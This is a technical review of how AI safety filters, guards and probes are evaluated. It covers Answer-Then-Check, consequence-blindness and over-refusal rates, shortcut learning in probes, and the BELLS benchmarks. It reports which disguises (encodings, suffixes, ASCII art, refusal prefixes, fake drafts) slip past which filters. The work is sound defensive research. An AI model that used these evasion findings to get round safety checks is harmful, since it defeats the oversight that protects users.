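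In some of its errors, GPT-5.5 went back to matching topics. It reacted to words in a conversation without checking who had said them or whether the speaker agreed, so it could count a forbidden claim against a chatbot that had only quoted or denied it.

A guard may also ignore the policy and rely on what it learned in training. *LPG* tested this by deleting only the rule that a conversation broke, which made the conversation acceptable under the remaining rules. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to enforce policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. A builder who writes uplift into a policy therefore can't assume that the guard will apply that rule, but can easily test this by deleting the rule and checking whether the verdicts change.

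Cao and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a policy with Llama Guard's 14 categories. The model stopped about 56% of the harmful replies to requests that another model had rewritten, compared with 17% for Llama Guard. But the sample verdict in its instructions listed "jailbreak" as a category alongside "crime", so part of the improvement may come from recognising attack form. The comparison also covered only harmful requests, on which a guard can score well by flagging too much.

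A guard that reads a written policy isn't always the best choice, even when the policy is clear. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, slightly above GPT-5's 43.2%, but classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples did better on complex tasks. The reasoning also takes time and computing power, which TechInformed notes can limit always-on use.

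### Drafting the answer and checking it

A disguised request can hide what it is for, but a useful answer has to contain the useful part. Cao and colleagues built a method on this idea, which they call Answer-Then-Check. They train a model to work in three steps:

1. The model summarises, in one to five sentences, the answer it would give, even if that answer is harmful.
2. It compares the summary with a set of safety policies and explains whether it breaks any of them.
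3. It answers or refuses, and the user sees only this last part.

If a user asks a model playing a pirate cook for a pancake recipe, the draft mentions flour, eggs and milk, and the check finds nothing wrong. If the user asks the pirate for help with a serious crime, the draft should describe the crime, and the role-play no longer affects the check.

The training set has 80,426 examples. The largest group, 29,072 harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, teaches the model that a template alone is no reason to refuse. Most models refuse to draft harmful answers, so Cao and colleagues took those drafts from a model whose makers had removed its safety training. They then checked each draft with Llama Guard 3 and kept only harmful requests with unsafe drafts and harmless requests with safe ones.

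After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies in 95.8% of cases, averaged over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack. The original model did so in 65.3%, or 87.1% when Llama Guard checked its replies. A grader other than Llama Guard produced these figures. The trained model also answered slightly more of the harmless requests that look suspicious than the original did (95.0% against 93.3%).

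The method fails when the draft is harmful and the check passes it. This happened on none of the plain harmful requests, 7.99% of requests that another model had rewritten, 1.28% of requests rephrased to be persuasive, and 0.32% of requests in nested fiction. The average over the four groups was 2.40%.

These are shares of all prompts, including those with harmless drafts, so they overstate the check's reliability. A different grader gave the drafts for the rewritten requests an average harm score of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. If roughly a fifth of those drafts were harmful, the check passed more than a third of the harmful ones. Llama Guard also classified the drafts as harmful or harmless, and it had helped select the training data. The low average therefore partly measures how well the model learned to match Llama Guard's classifications.

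A draft can also be too vague to judge. In one failure, a question about a weapon had become a question about a survival story, and Cao and colleagues concede that a person might also have passed the draft. An attacker who knows the format can exploit the same weakness by adding a fake, empty draft to the request. This lowered the share of safe replies to rewritten requests from 89.8% to 78.3% but made little difference to the other three groups.

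With the extra steps, Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, took 77 seconds on a set of mathematics questions, up from 58. A version that skips the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds, but the model must then judge from the request alone whether it looks ordinary, and drafting was meant to replace that judgement. The method saved time on harmful requests because a refusal is shorter than a full answer.

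Answer-Then-Check changes the model itself, but a builder could turn it into a separate filter by having a second model write the draft and a guard check it. The second model would have to draft harmful answers rather than refuse, and it would need about as much knowledge as the model it protects, since a poor draft makes a dangerous request look harmless. Another version of the method raised the share of safe replies to 99.6%, but it would not suit a filter because its training rewards safe drafts as well as safe answers, so the drafts no longer show what a harmful answer would contain.

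### Consequence-blindness

Wu and colleagues argue that models comply with jailbreaks and refuse harmless requests for the same reason, which they call consequence-blindness. The models respond to how a request sounds and give too little weight to the consequences of answering.

To test this, they divide a request into a background, which gives the context, and a question, which sets the task. The semantic risk, s, is 1 if the background sounds dangerous and 0 if it does not. The outcome risk, o, is 1 if answering the question would have a dangerous effect in the world and 0 otherwise. When s and o are equal, a model can respond correctly by looking at either. When they differ, a model that follows s makes one of two errors, as in this example from their work:

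| | Question about the law on owning lock picks (o = 0) | Question about how to pick a house lock (o = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring background (s = 0) | A criminology student asks. The model should answer. | A trainee locksmith asks. Answering is the jailbreak error. |
| Alarming background (s = 1) | Someone who has been picking the neighbours' locks asks. Refusing is the over-refusal error. | Someone who plans to enter a stranger's flat asks. The model should refuse. |

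Their test, CB-Bench, has 150 such groups of four requests, 600 in total, on 15 subjects in biotechnology, finance, computing, manufacturing and everyday techniques. GPT-4o wrote the requests and the researchers filtered them by hand. The jailbreak rate is the share of harmful questions the model answers with the reassuring background, out of those it refuses with the alarming one. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless questions the model refuses with the alarming background, out of those it answers with the reassuring one.

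Among the 12 models tested, those with lower jailbreak rates mostly had higher over-refusal rates. Llama 3 8B had a jailbreak rate of 17.9% and an over-refusal rate of 64.6%. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a jailbreak rate of 83.8% and an over-refusal rate of 8.7%.

The two labels don't exactly match the three meanings of harm. The background usually states the user's purpose, so s combines purpose with alarming wording. The label s also differs from attack form, because a trainee locksmith's question has no template or encoding. The label o is closer to consequence, but it is a yes-or-no judgement that leaves out uplift. Hobby books explain how to pick locks, and many people would think it reasonable to help the trainee.

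Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the problem with a prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-7B harmful requests under three kinds of attack and, separately, harmless requests containing alarming words. The table shows the share of requests it answered with no added prompt, with a general safety prompt, and with a prompt to consider consequences.

| Requests | No prompt | Safety prompt | Consequence prompt |
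|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 35.3% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Harmful, persuasive rephrasing | 72.8% | 35.0% | 27.0% |
| Harmful, optimised suffix | 76.0% | 58.2% | 61.2% |
| Harmful, misleading prefix | 84.2% | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 65.6% | 45.7% | 50.0% |

The consequence prompt helped most against persuasive rephrasing, where the disguise lies in the meaning of the text. It did no better than the safety prompt against optimised suffixes, and the three-point difference between them is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. A suffix probably interferes with how the model processes the request, and advice about consequences does not undo that. The model answered more harmless requests with the consequence prompt than with the safety prompt, but still about 16 percentage points fewer than with no prompt.

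Training worked better than the consequence prompt against optimised suffixes, but worse against persuasive rephrasing. The training set, CS-Chain-4k, pairs 4,000 requests with replies that reason about consequences first. Of these requests, 2,400 are harmful, three-quarters of them disguised, and 1,600 are harmless but sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 37.3% of the requests with optimised suffixes, compared with 61.2% with the consequence prompt, and 35.3% of the persuasive rephrasings, compared with 27.0%. It also answered 70.6% of harmless requests with alarming words, up from 65.6% before training.

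On CB-Bench, however, the over-refusal rate rose from 26.0% to 53.2%, while the jailbreak rate fell from 60.6% to 16.7%. The results probably conflict because the harmless requests differ. The training taught the model to ignore an alarming word, but CB-Bench's alarming backgrounds often contain an admission of wrongdoing, and the model became more likely to refuse requests that included one.

Reasoning about consequences may also account for only part of the improvement. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on the same requests but with ordinary safety reasoning, its over-refusal rate on CB-Bench was 55.0% and it answered 42.2% of the persuasive rephrasings. These results are only slightly worse than those with consequence reasoning, so most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of training requests.

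All these experiments measure whether a model refuses, so they apply only partly to filters. The four-way design applies directly, because anyone can run CB-Bench's requests through a filter and see whether its verdicts follow s or o. The prompt results are weaker evidence about filters, since a filter doesn't have to satisfy a user and optimised suffixes often work on only one model.

A filter could also use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Wu and colleagues trained a probe on requests where s and o agree, then tested it on requests where they differ. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe identified the outcome risk almost perfectly, so the activations contained this information even though the model's responses did not always reflect it.

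### Harmfulness scores and actual output

A probe that recognises harmful requests might still miss the attacks that work. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested this with a score computed from attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the score to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it to 100 of each, in both plain and wrapped versions. The model answered all of them, and Llama Guard 3 graded the replies.

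The score did well on the task it was trained for. Harmful plain requests scored higher than harmless ones in 93.6% of pairs, and in 80.3% of pairs when both requests were wrapped. But wrapping also raised the number of harmful replies from 5 to 27 out of 100. When wrapped harmful requests that had succeeded were paired with ones that had failed, the successful request scored higher only 22% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

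Luo and colleagues set their filter's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless requests. The filter blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway (42.5%), but only 4 of the 27 that would have worked (14.8%). Among the attacks it let through, 35% produced a harmful reply, compared with 27% without the filter. The filter still reduced the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23, while blocking at random with the same false positive rate would have prevented only one or two.

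By the definition of consequence used so far, blocking a failed attack is correct, because the request was harmful and a full answer would have done damage. But a filter is useful when it catches harmful requests that the model does not refuse, and this one mostly duplicated the model's own refusals. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a good disguise may weaken the internal signs of harm that the score relies on, while also making the model more willing to answer.

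The reversal appeared clearly on both Llama and Qwen. On Mistral, which already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, the score was close to chance. Across seven stronger attack methods and two graders, 6 of the 14 results were clearly below chance and none was clearly above. Llama Guard separates harmful from harmless requests well, but when given only the wrapped requests, it correctly identified which of two attacks had worked 51% of the time.

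The main result is based on only 27 attacks that an automatic grader judged successful. A second grader, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 of the 27 replies as harmful, though the score performed equally badly by that count. The score also failed when a disguise completely hid a request's meaning. It separated harmful from harmless requests no better than chance when Luo and colleagues encoded both in Base64.

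A filter can do better if its builder trains it on how the model responded to each request. Luo and colleagues used the same internal features but labelled each request by whether it had produced a harmful reply. Their score ranked a successful attack above a failed one 93.0% of the time, and 87.5% of the time for kinds of wrapper absent from its training. On WildJailbreak, a separate set of more varied jailbreaks, the figure was 72.5%, compared with 65.1% for a simple classifier that used only the words. Such a score predicts whether one model will give a harmful answer, so the builder has to collect new replies and check the score again whenever that model changes.

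## Checking which signal a trained filter has learned

A classifier learns whatever separates its two training classes, so a filter trained on requests labelled by harm may not learn to predict consequences. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a classifier picks up an easy rule that works on its training data but not in general. They also call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

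One way to look for a shortcut is to find the smallest meaningful change to an input that changes the classifier's output. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with images. If making a watermark more opaque changes the output while the object stays the same, the classifier has probably learned to recognise the watermark.

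The harmful requests in a training set often come from one research team and the harmless ones from another, so the two groups can differ in ways unrelated to harm, such as length, phrasing and punctuation. Suppose every harmful request begins with "How do I" and every harmless one begins with "Write". A filter can score 100% by separating questions from commands, and it will then flag "How do I make pancakes?" This filter has learned only the wording of its training data. It hasn't learned to detect attack form, because the training set contained no jailbreaks.

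### Changing the content and keeping the sentence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for such shortcuts in probes meant to detect harmful requests. They ran each request through an open model and recorded the activations at the request's last token. They trained a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, to separate a harmful collection from a harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% in every combination when the test requests came from the same two collections.

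The probes did much worse on new collections. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two collections of harmful requests. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes caught 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% in AdvBench, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. They also passed 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in Dolly, another unfamiliar collection. The probes therefore passed most unfamiliar requests, harmful or not, which suggests that they had learned to recognise the particular harmful collection they were trained on.

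Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers to see how much the words alone could explain. These classifiers only compare how often each word or short run of words occurs in the harmful and harmless training requests, yet they scored between 84% and 100% on familiar collections, mostly above 95%. A high score on familiar collections is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned anything more than word counting, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on words.

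In the main experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of a request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length the same. It then reworded the harmless version. The table gives results for AdvBench and HarmBench on three models. The first two examples follow the paper's, and the third is invented.

| Version of the request | Example | Correct verdict | Verdicts that were correct |
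|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How to make a bomb | Harmful | 98.6% to 99.5% |
| Harmless content, same sentence pattern | How to make bread | Harmless | 20.6% to 36.5% |
| Harmless content, new wording | What are the steps for baking a loaf? | Harmless | 82.7% to 100% |

Across the four harmful collections in the experiment, the probe's accuracy on the swapped requests ranged from 8% to 37%. The correct verdict for a swapped request is "harmless", so at 8% accuracy the probe still flagged 92% of them.

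The paper's wording makes this easy to misread. Wang and colleagues write that a classifier that understood harm should do much worse on the swapped requests, which would be true only if "harmful" were still the correct answer. They also write in a table caption that accuracy on these requests stayed high, but the table shows it falling sharply. The rewording result settles the correct reading, because accuracy recovered when the same harmless content had a new sentence pattern. Their explanation is that the probes had mistaken harmless content for harmful because of its phrasing.

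The experiment has two weaknesses. First, some swapped requests may have been nonsense. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded like the original words and also made sense, but one of the examples it was given turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Second, the probes had apparently been trained on many of the original requests. One collection, MaliciousInstruct, has only 100 requests, so a held-out fifth would contain 20 and every score would be a multiple of 5%, yet the reported scores include 11% and 37%. If so, a swapped request could closely resemble a training example labelled harmful, which would make the test harsher than one with entirely new sentences.

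The design also lacks a fourth version that keeps the harmful content but changes the wording. A consequence predictor should still flag that version. The tests on new collections partly make up for this omission because they contain harmful requests in unfamiliar wording. The probes missed most of those requests.

Changing the classifier or the layer made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the swapped requests, and probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on a new collection. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on four collections, so they could evidently recognise plain harmful requests better than the probes could. But Wang and colleagues report no such test on the swapped requests, so the models' answers might also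 depend partly on wording.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

A builder can detect some shortcuts without rewriting requests, by testing the filter on a dataset from a source it has never seen. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a hidden password, and harmless text such as business emails.

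An ordinary test holds back part of every dataset, so each test prompt has others from the same source in the training set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing works differently:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once, then pool the results.

Fomin compared the two methods using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for a score that ranks prompts at random and 1 for one that ranks them perfectly. Luo and colleagues' percentages of correctly ordered pairs measure the same thing.

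A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The probe wrongly ranked about 1 in 250 pairs of positive and negative examples in the ordinary test, and about 1 in 11 when the dataset was new. Across four models, the difference in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The loss varied greatly between datasets. Six of them came with official test sets, which allowed a direct comparison of accuracy.

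| Dataset | Main content | Source in training | Source left out | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
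| safeguard | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. One model's result on a dataset is also a poor guide to another model's result on it. When the dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

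Shortcuts are a plausible explanation, because 11 of the 17 datasets in this test (Fomin merged two similar ones) were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier can label a prompt from one of these datasets correctly just by recognising its source. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source from the model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a similar effect in another model, where a probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections from each other better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

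Fomin also checked which features the probe relied on. For this he used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight, and Fomin measured how well that weight survived when datasets were missing:

retention = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without that dataset ÷ weight with every dataset)

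Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Removing one dataset at a time usually lowers the weight to about 1.9, but removing one particular dataset lowers it to 0.3. The feature's retention is then 0.3 ÷ 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its apparent value comes from that dataset.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% were on Gemma 3 27B. Eight of the 14 were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active mainly on malicious prompts, so they looked like real signs of an attack until the dataset they depended on was left out. The share of shortcuts depends heavily on the threshold. On Llama, it would be 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

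This analysis does not show that the shortcuts caused the drop. When Fomin deleted all 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy on left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset, which suggests the probe uses some of the same information to recognise attacks.

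A filter may also score lower on a left-out dataset because that dataset contains a kind of attack the others lack, or because its makers defined harmful differently. Fomin's "malicious" label covers both harm and attack form, so an attempt to extract a password from a chatbot counts as malicious even if the password protects nothing. A good score on left-out datasets therefore shows that a filter transfers, but not which signal it uses.

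A further test, which left whole categories out of training, comes closer to separating the signals. The probe caught an average of 71.1% of direct harmful requests when one collection of them was left out and another stayed in training, but 44.6% when both were left out. Training on jailbreaks and injections therefore helped the probe detect direct harmful requests much less than training on another collection of such requests did. For jailbreaks, leaving out the whole category made almost no difference (70.8% against 69.8%).

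AUC also doesn't reflect the choice of threshold, because it measures only how the scores are ordered. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a curated collection to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. They then tested the detector built by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, on harmless prompts from real users. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. Changing the stored prompts also changed which attacks such detectors caught, and could improve coverage of one kind of attack while worsening coverage of another.

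### Larger filters and better training data

These probes were simple classifiers. Wang and colleagues trained each one on just two collections, and Fomin's main probe used the activations at a single token. A larger filter trained on more varied data might learn a signal closer to harm.

Large models can learn shortcuts too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined full language models used as guards to judge replies. Builders often get harmless training replies from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful ones from models without safety training. In the WildGuard filter's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "harmless". A guard can therefore learn that a refusal makes a reply safe, whatever else the reply contains.

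Feng and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of harmful replies without changing the rest. WildGuard had caught 67.4% of the original replies. The added sentence changed its verdict from "harmful" to "harmless" on 37.7% of all the replies, more than half of those it had caught. Three neutral sentences together changed the verdict on only 0.7%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, had the same weakness. Smaller versions of a guard were usually more affected than larger ones.

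Training on more varied examples seems to help. Two guards trained on Aegis2, a dataset that includes safe replies offering alternatives or explaining dangers, changed their verdicts on only about 5% of harmful replies, close to the rate for neutral sentences. The guards differ in other ways too, so the training data may not be the whole reason. Feng and colleagues also reduced the average share of changed verdicts in seven existing guards from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining them, by switching off a small set of internal components.

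Probes can also do better when the builder chooses the signal carefully. Wu and colleagues' probe recognised outcome risk even when a request's wording suggested otherwise. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions in a model's activations that track harmfulness and refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm. A detector based on the harmfulness direction matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B across several kinds of jailbreak.

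This is better evidence than accuracy on familiar data, because changing the signal changed the model's judgement. Probes built for real products are also much stronger than the simplest ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that a basic linear probe missed 70.5% of cyberattack requests in known jailbreaks, while an improved design missed 2.4%. The improved probe still missed 42.5% of cyberattack requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

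Adding more harmful examples to the training data can make a filter flag more harmless requests. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a probe trained on one harmful collection flagged 12% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Adding a second harmful collection raised the figure to 64%. The AUC barely changed (from 0.79 to 0.78), so the extra data had mainly raised the scores of harmful and harmless requests alike.

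A more direct remedy is to train on pairs of requests that differ only in what makes one of them harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter trained on such pairs for each of its harmful subcategories. The harmless request in each pair keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary of the harmful one but changes the user's intent or the framing. The smaller version of the filter, with 0.8 billion parameters, had the highest average F1 score among the open guards its developers compared, some of which had up to 27 billion. The developers compared whole systems, so the results don't show how much the pairs contributed.

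These pairs can also create a new shortcut. If the harmless request in each pair usually mentions teaching, journalism or defence, a filter can learn that such a purpose makes any request safe. It would then allow anything the trainee locksmith asked for. To teach the filter to predict consequences, a builder also needs pairs in which the stated purpose stays the same but the effect of a full answer changes.

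### A test plan

The following checks need only a few hundred requests and someone to read them. The builder should run the checks at the threshold the filter will use in practice.

1. **Word-count baseline.** Train a naive Bayes classifier on the same data as the filter and compare the two on the same test set. If their scores are close, that test set cannot show that the filter has learned more than words.
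2. **Left-out dataset.** Retrain the filter without one whole dataset, test it on that dataset, and repeat for the others. If the filter comes from a company that keeps its training data secret, use newly written requests instead. Include direct harmful requests as well as jailbreaks.
3. **Content swap.** Take 100 direct harmful requests and 100 in jailbreak templates, all of which the filter flags. Replace the harmful content with something harmless and leave the rest alone. A person should check that each result makes sense and really is harmless.
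4. **Rewording.** Rewrite both the harmful originals and their harmless swaps in plain new sentences, without any template. Check that the rewriting hasn't changed what a full answer would enable.

Before the swap, a builder can choose which features to keep fixed by using a screen from *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. The screen uses training examples that contain a suspected cue but whose true label is the opposite of what the cue suggests. For instance, if the filter flags 30% of harmless requests with role-play and 2% of those without it, role-play is worth testing further.

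The table shows what to expect from a filter that follows only one signal.

| Test | Form detector | Filter that learned its dataset's wording | Consequence predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter as a baseline, on new direct harmful requests | Filter does no better | Filter does about as well | Filter does clearly better |
| Direct harmful requests from a left-out dataset | Passes them | Catches far fewer than in familiar data | Catches nearly as many |
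| Harmful content swapped out, template kept | Still flags | Still flags | Passes |
| Harmful content swapped out, direct request | Passes | Still flags | Passes |
| Harmful original, reworded without a template | Passes | Flags far fewer | Still flags |
| Harmless swap, reworded without a template | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If the builder cannot find 100 direct harmful requests that the filter flags, that is already a strong sign of a form detector.

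Most real filters will fall between the columns. Suppose a filter flags 60 of the 100 swapped requests in templates and 85 of the 100 harmful originals after rewording. It has learned something about harm, but a template is often enough to trigger it. With 100 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the builder needs a larger sample to compare two filters with similar results. The builder can add the 60 wrongly flagged swaps to the next round of training, labeled "harmless", but will then need new swaps for the next test.

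## Testing a filter on attacks it has not seen

A deployed filter will encounter jailbreaks invented after its builder collected the training data. The builder therefore needs to know the filter's transfer, meaning how well it works on attacks or datasets absent from its training. Outsiders can only estimate transfer for commercial filters because most companies keep their training data secret. Testers write new prompts, but they don't know whether a filter was trained on similar ones.

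### The BELLS benchmark

At the start of 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues ran BELLS, an early independent test of this kind, on models that are now old. They collected 990 plain prompts, split evenly among harmless, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions in three families. Syntactic attacks encode or reverse the request, narrative attacks put it into a ready-made template, and generative attacks have another model rewrite it.

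Five of the filters were products built for filtering: NeMo, Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and Meta's first Prompt Guard. The other six were general models, such as GPT-4, given a short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. NeMo also uses a general model, sending the prompt to GPT-3.5 with a longer instruction.

The paper's main table appears to have its first two column headings swapped. As printed, LLM Guard catches 79.9% of plain harmful requests and 0.2% of jailbreaks. But in a second table, which breaks down plain requests by type of harm, LLM Guard catches almost none. Lakera Guard's rates in that table average 66.5%, the same figure the main table gives as its rate on jailbreaks. This report uses the corrected order.

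| Filter | Harmful requests in a jailbreak, flagged | Plain harmful requests, flagged | Plain harmless requests, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

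LLM Guard and Prompt Guard behave like detectors of attack form, since they miss nearly every undisguised harmful request. DeepSeek V3, by contrast, catches fewer harmful requests when a jailbreak disguises them.

The two approaches also failed on different families of attack. According to a post by Mariaccia and colleagues, LLM Guard did well on nested stories and on requests rewritten by another model, but caught 0% of requests encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal. General models did well on narrative attacks and struggled with generative ones, though the generative result rests on only 60 harmful prompts, compared with 3,557 narrative and 548 syntactic ones. Narrative attacks carry about 70% of the weight in the jailbreak column, so a filter that recognizes the popular templates can score well there without generalizing to new attacks.

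The post also reports that specialised filters flagged questions in jailbreak templates regardless of content, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. This error doesn't affect the benchmark's ranking, because the score counts false positives only on plain harmless prompts. The score is a quarter of each detection rate plus half of (1 − that false positive rate), so a filter that flags nothing scores 0.5. GPT-4 scores 0.93. LLM Guard scores 0.70, which seems generous for a filter that passes almost every plainly worded request for help with a crime.

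Mariaccia and colleagues also found that the general models often answered prompts that they themselves classified as harmful. Classification and response were inconsistent on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large, though these figures also include refusals of prompts that the model classified as harmless. A filter can therefore add protection even if it flags only prompts that the model itself would classify as harmful. For example, asking the same model to classify each prompt first, and to answer only those it classifies as harmless, would stop some harmful replies.

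GPT-4's lead may be slightly inflated, because GPT-4 also wrote the first draft of the labels. But a commenter on the post, whose team had studied layered defences, had similarly found that general models with a few worked examples in the prompt beat specialised guards of similar size, even after adjusting for false positives.

### BELLS-O and the cost of a general model

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 filters from 17 developers on the successor benchmark, BELLS-O, and the results were more mixed. General models no longer had an advantage on plain harmful requests. Qwen3Guard 8B, a specialised guard from Alibaba, caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of 300 harmless requests. The best general model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of the harmless requests. The difference in detection was not statistically significant.

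The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. The specialised products in BELLS were mostly jailbreak detectors, which Mariaccia and colleagues deliberately tested beyond their intended use, reasoning that a misuse filter must also handle plain requests. BELLS-O tests each specialised filter only on the task its maker designed it for. Its jailbreak comparison therefore included five dedicated detectors and 14 general models.

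The table compares some of the filters on price and speed. The jailbreak rows are averages over several datasets, and their false positive rates are measured on harmless requests that have the form of an attack.

| Filter | Task | Detection rate | False positive rate | Seconds per request | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Plain requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $129, or about $4 in batches |
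| gpt-oss-120b | Plain requests | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $64 |
| GPT-5.2 | Plain requests | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | about $490 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Jailbreaks | about 44% | about 26% | 0.03 | $20 |
| PIGuard | Jailbreaks | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $66 |
| GPT-5 nano | Jailbreaks | about 89% | 17.9% | 1.81 | $62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Jailbreaks | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1,049 |

A large closed model costs far more than a small detector, but a small general model can cost about the same. GPT-5 nano cost about as much as PIGuard, a dedicated detector, and did almost as well as GPT-5.2 on jailbreaks. When a company runs a filter itself, the cost depends mostly on how many requests the filter processes together. Batching requests and switching to a cheaper chip cut that cost by a median factor of 26. General models are consistently slower than dedicated detectors, however, and their median delay on jailbreaks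 was 37 times as long.

Another commenter on the BELLS post objected that having a model check its own traffic roughly doubles its running cost, which few companies would accept for ordinary chat. The reply was that a smaller model from the same company could do the checking for perhaps 10% extra. Nobody had tested that arrangement in BELLS, but GPT-5 nano's result makes it look reasonable.

### Results by technique

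BELLS-O builds its own jailbreak set by disguising each of 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests in nine ways, which together cover the 13 techniques. Because the harmless requests get the same disguises, the results show whether a filter responds to the disguise or to the underlying request. The table gives results for the median filter of each type.

| Disguise | General models: harmful flagged | General models: harmless flagged | Dedicated detectors: harmful flagged | Dedicated detectors: harmless flagged |
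|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Rare language | 80.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Request inside code-like markup | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Letters drawn with symbols (ASCII art) | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Sensitive words broken up | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
| Nonsense suffix | 90.8% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Role-play, fiction and appeals to authority | 85.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
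| Request after a list of harmless questions | 91.7% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Request in the middle of such a list | 89.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

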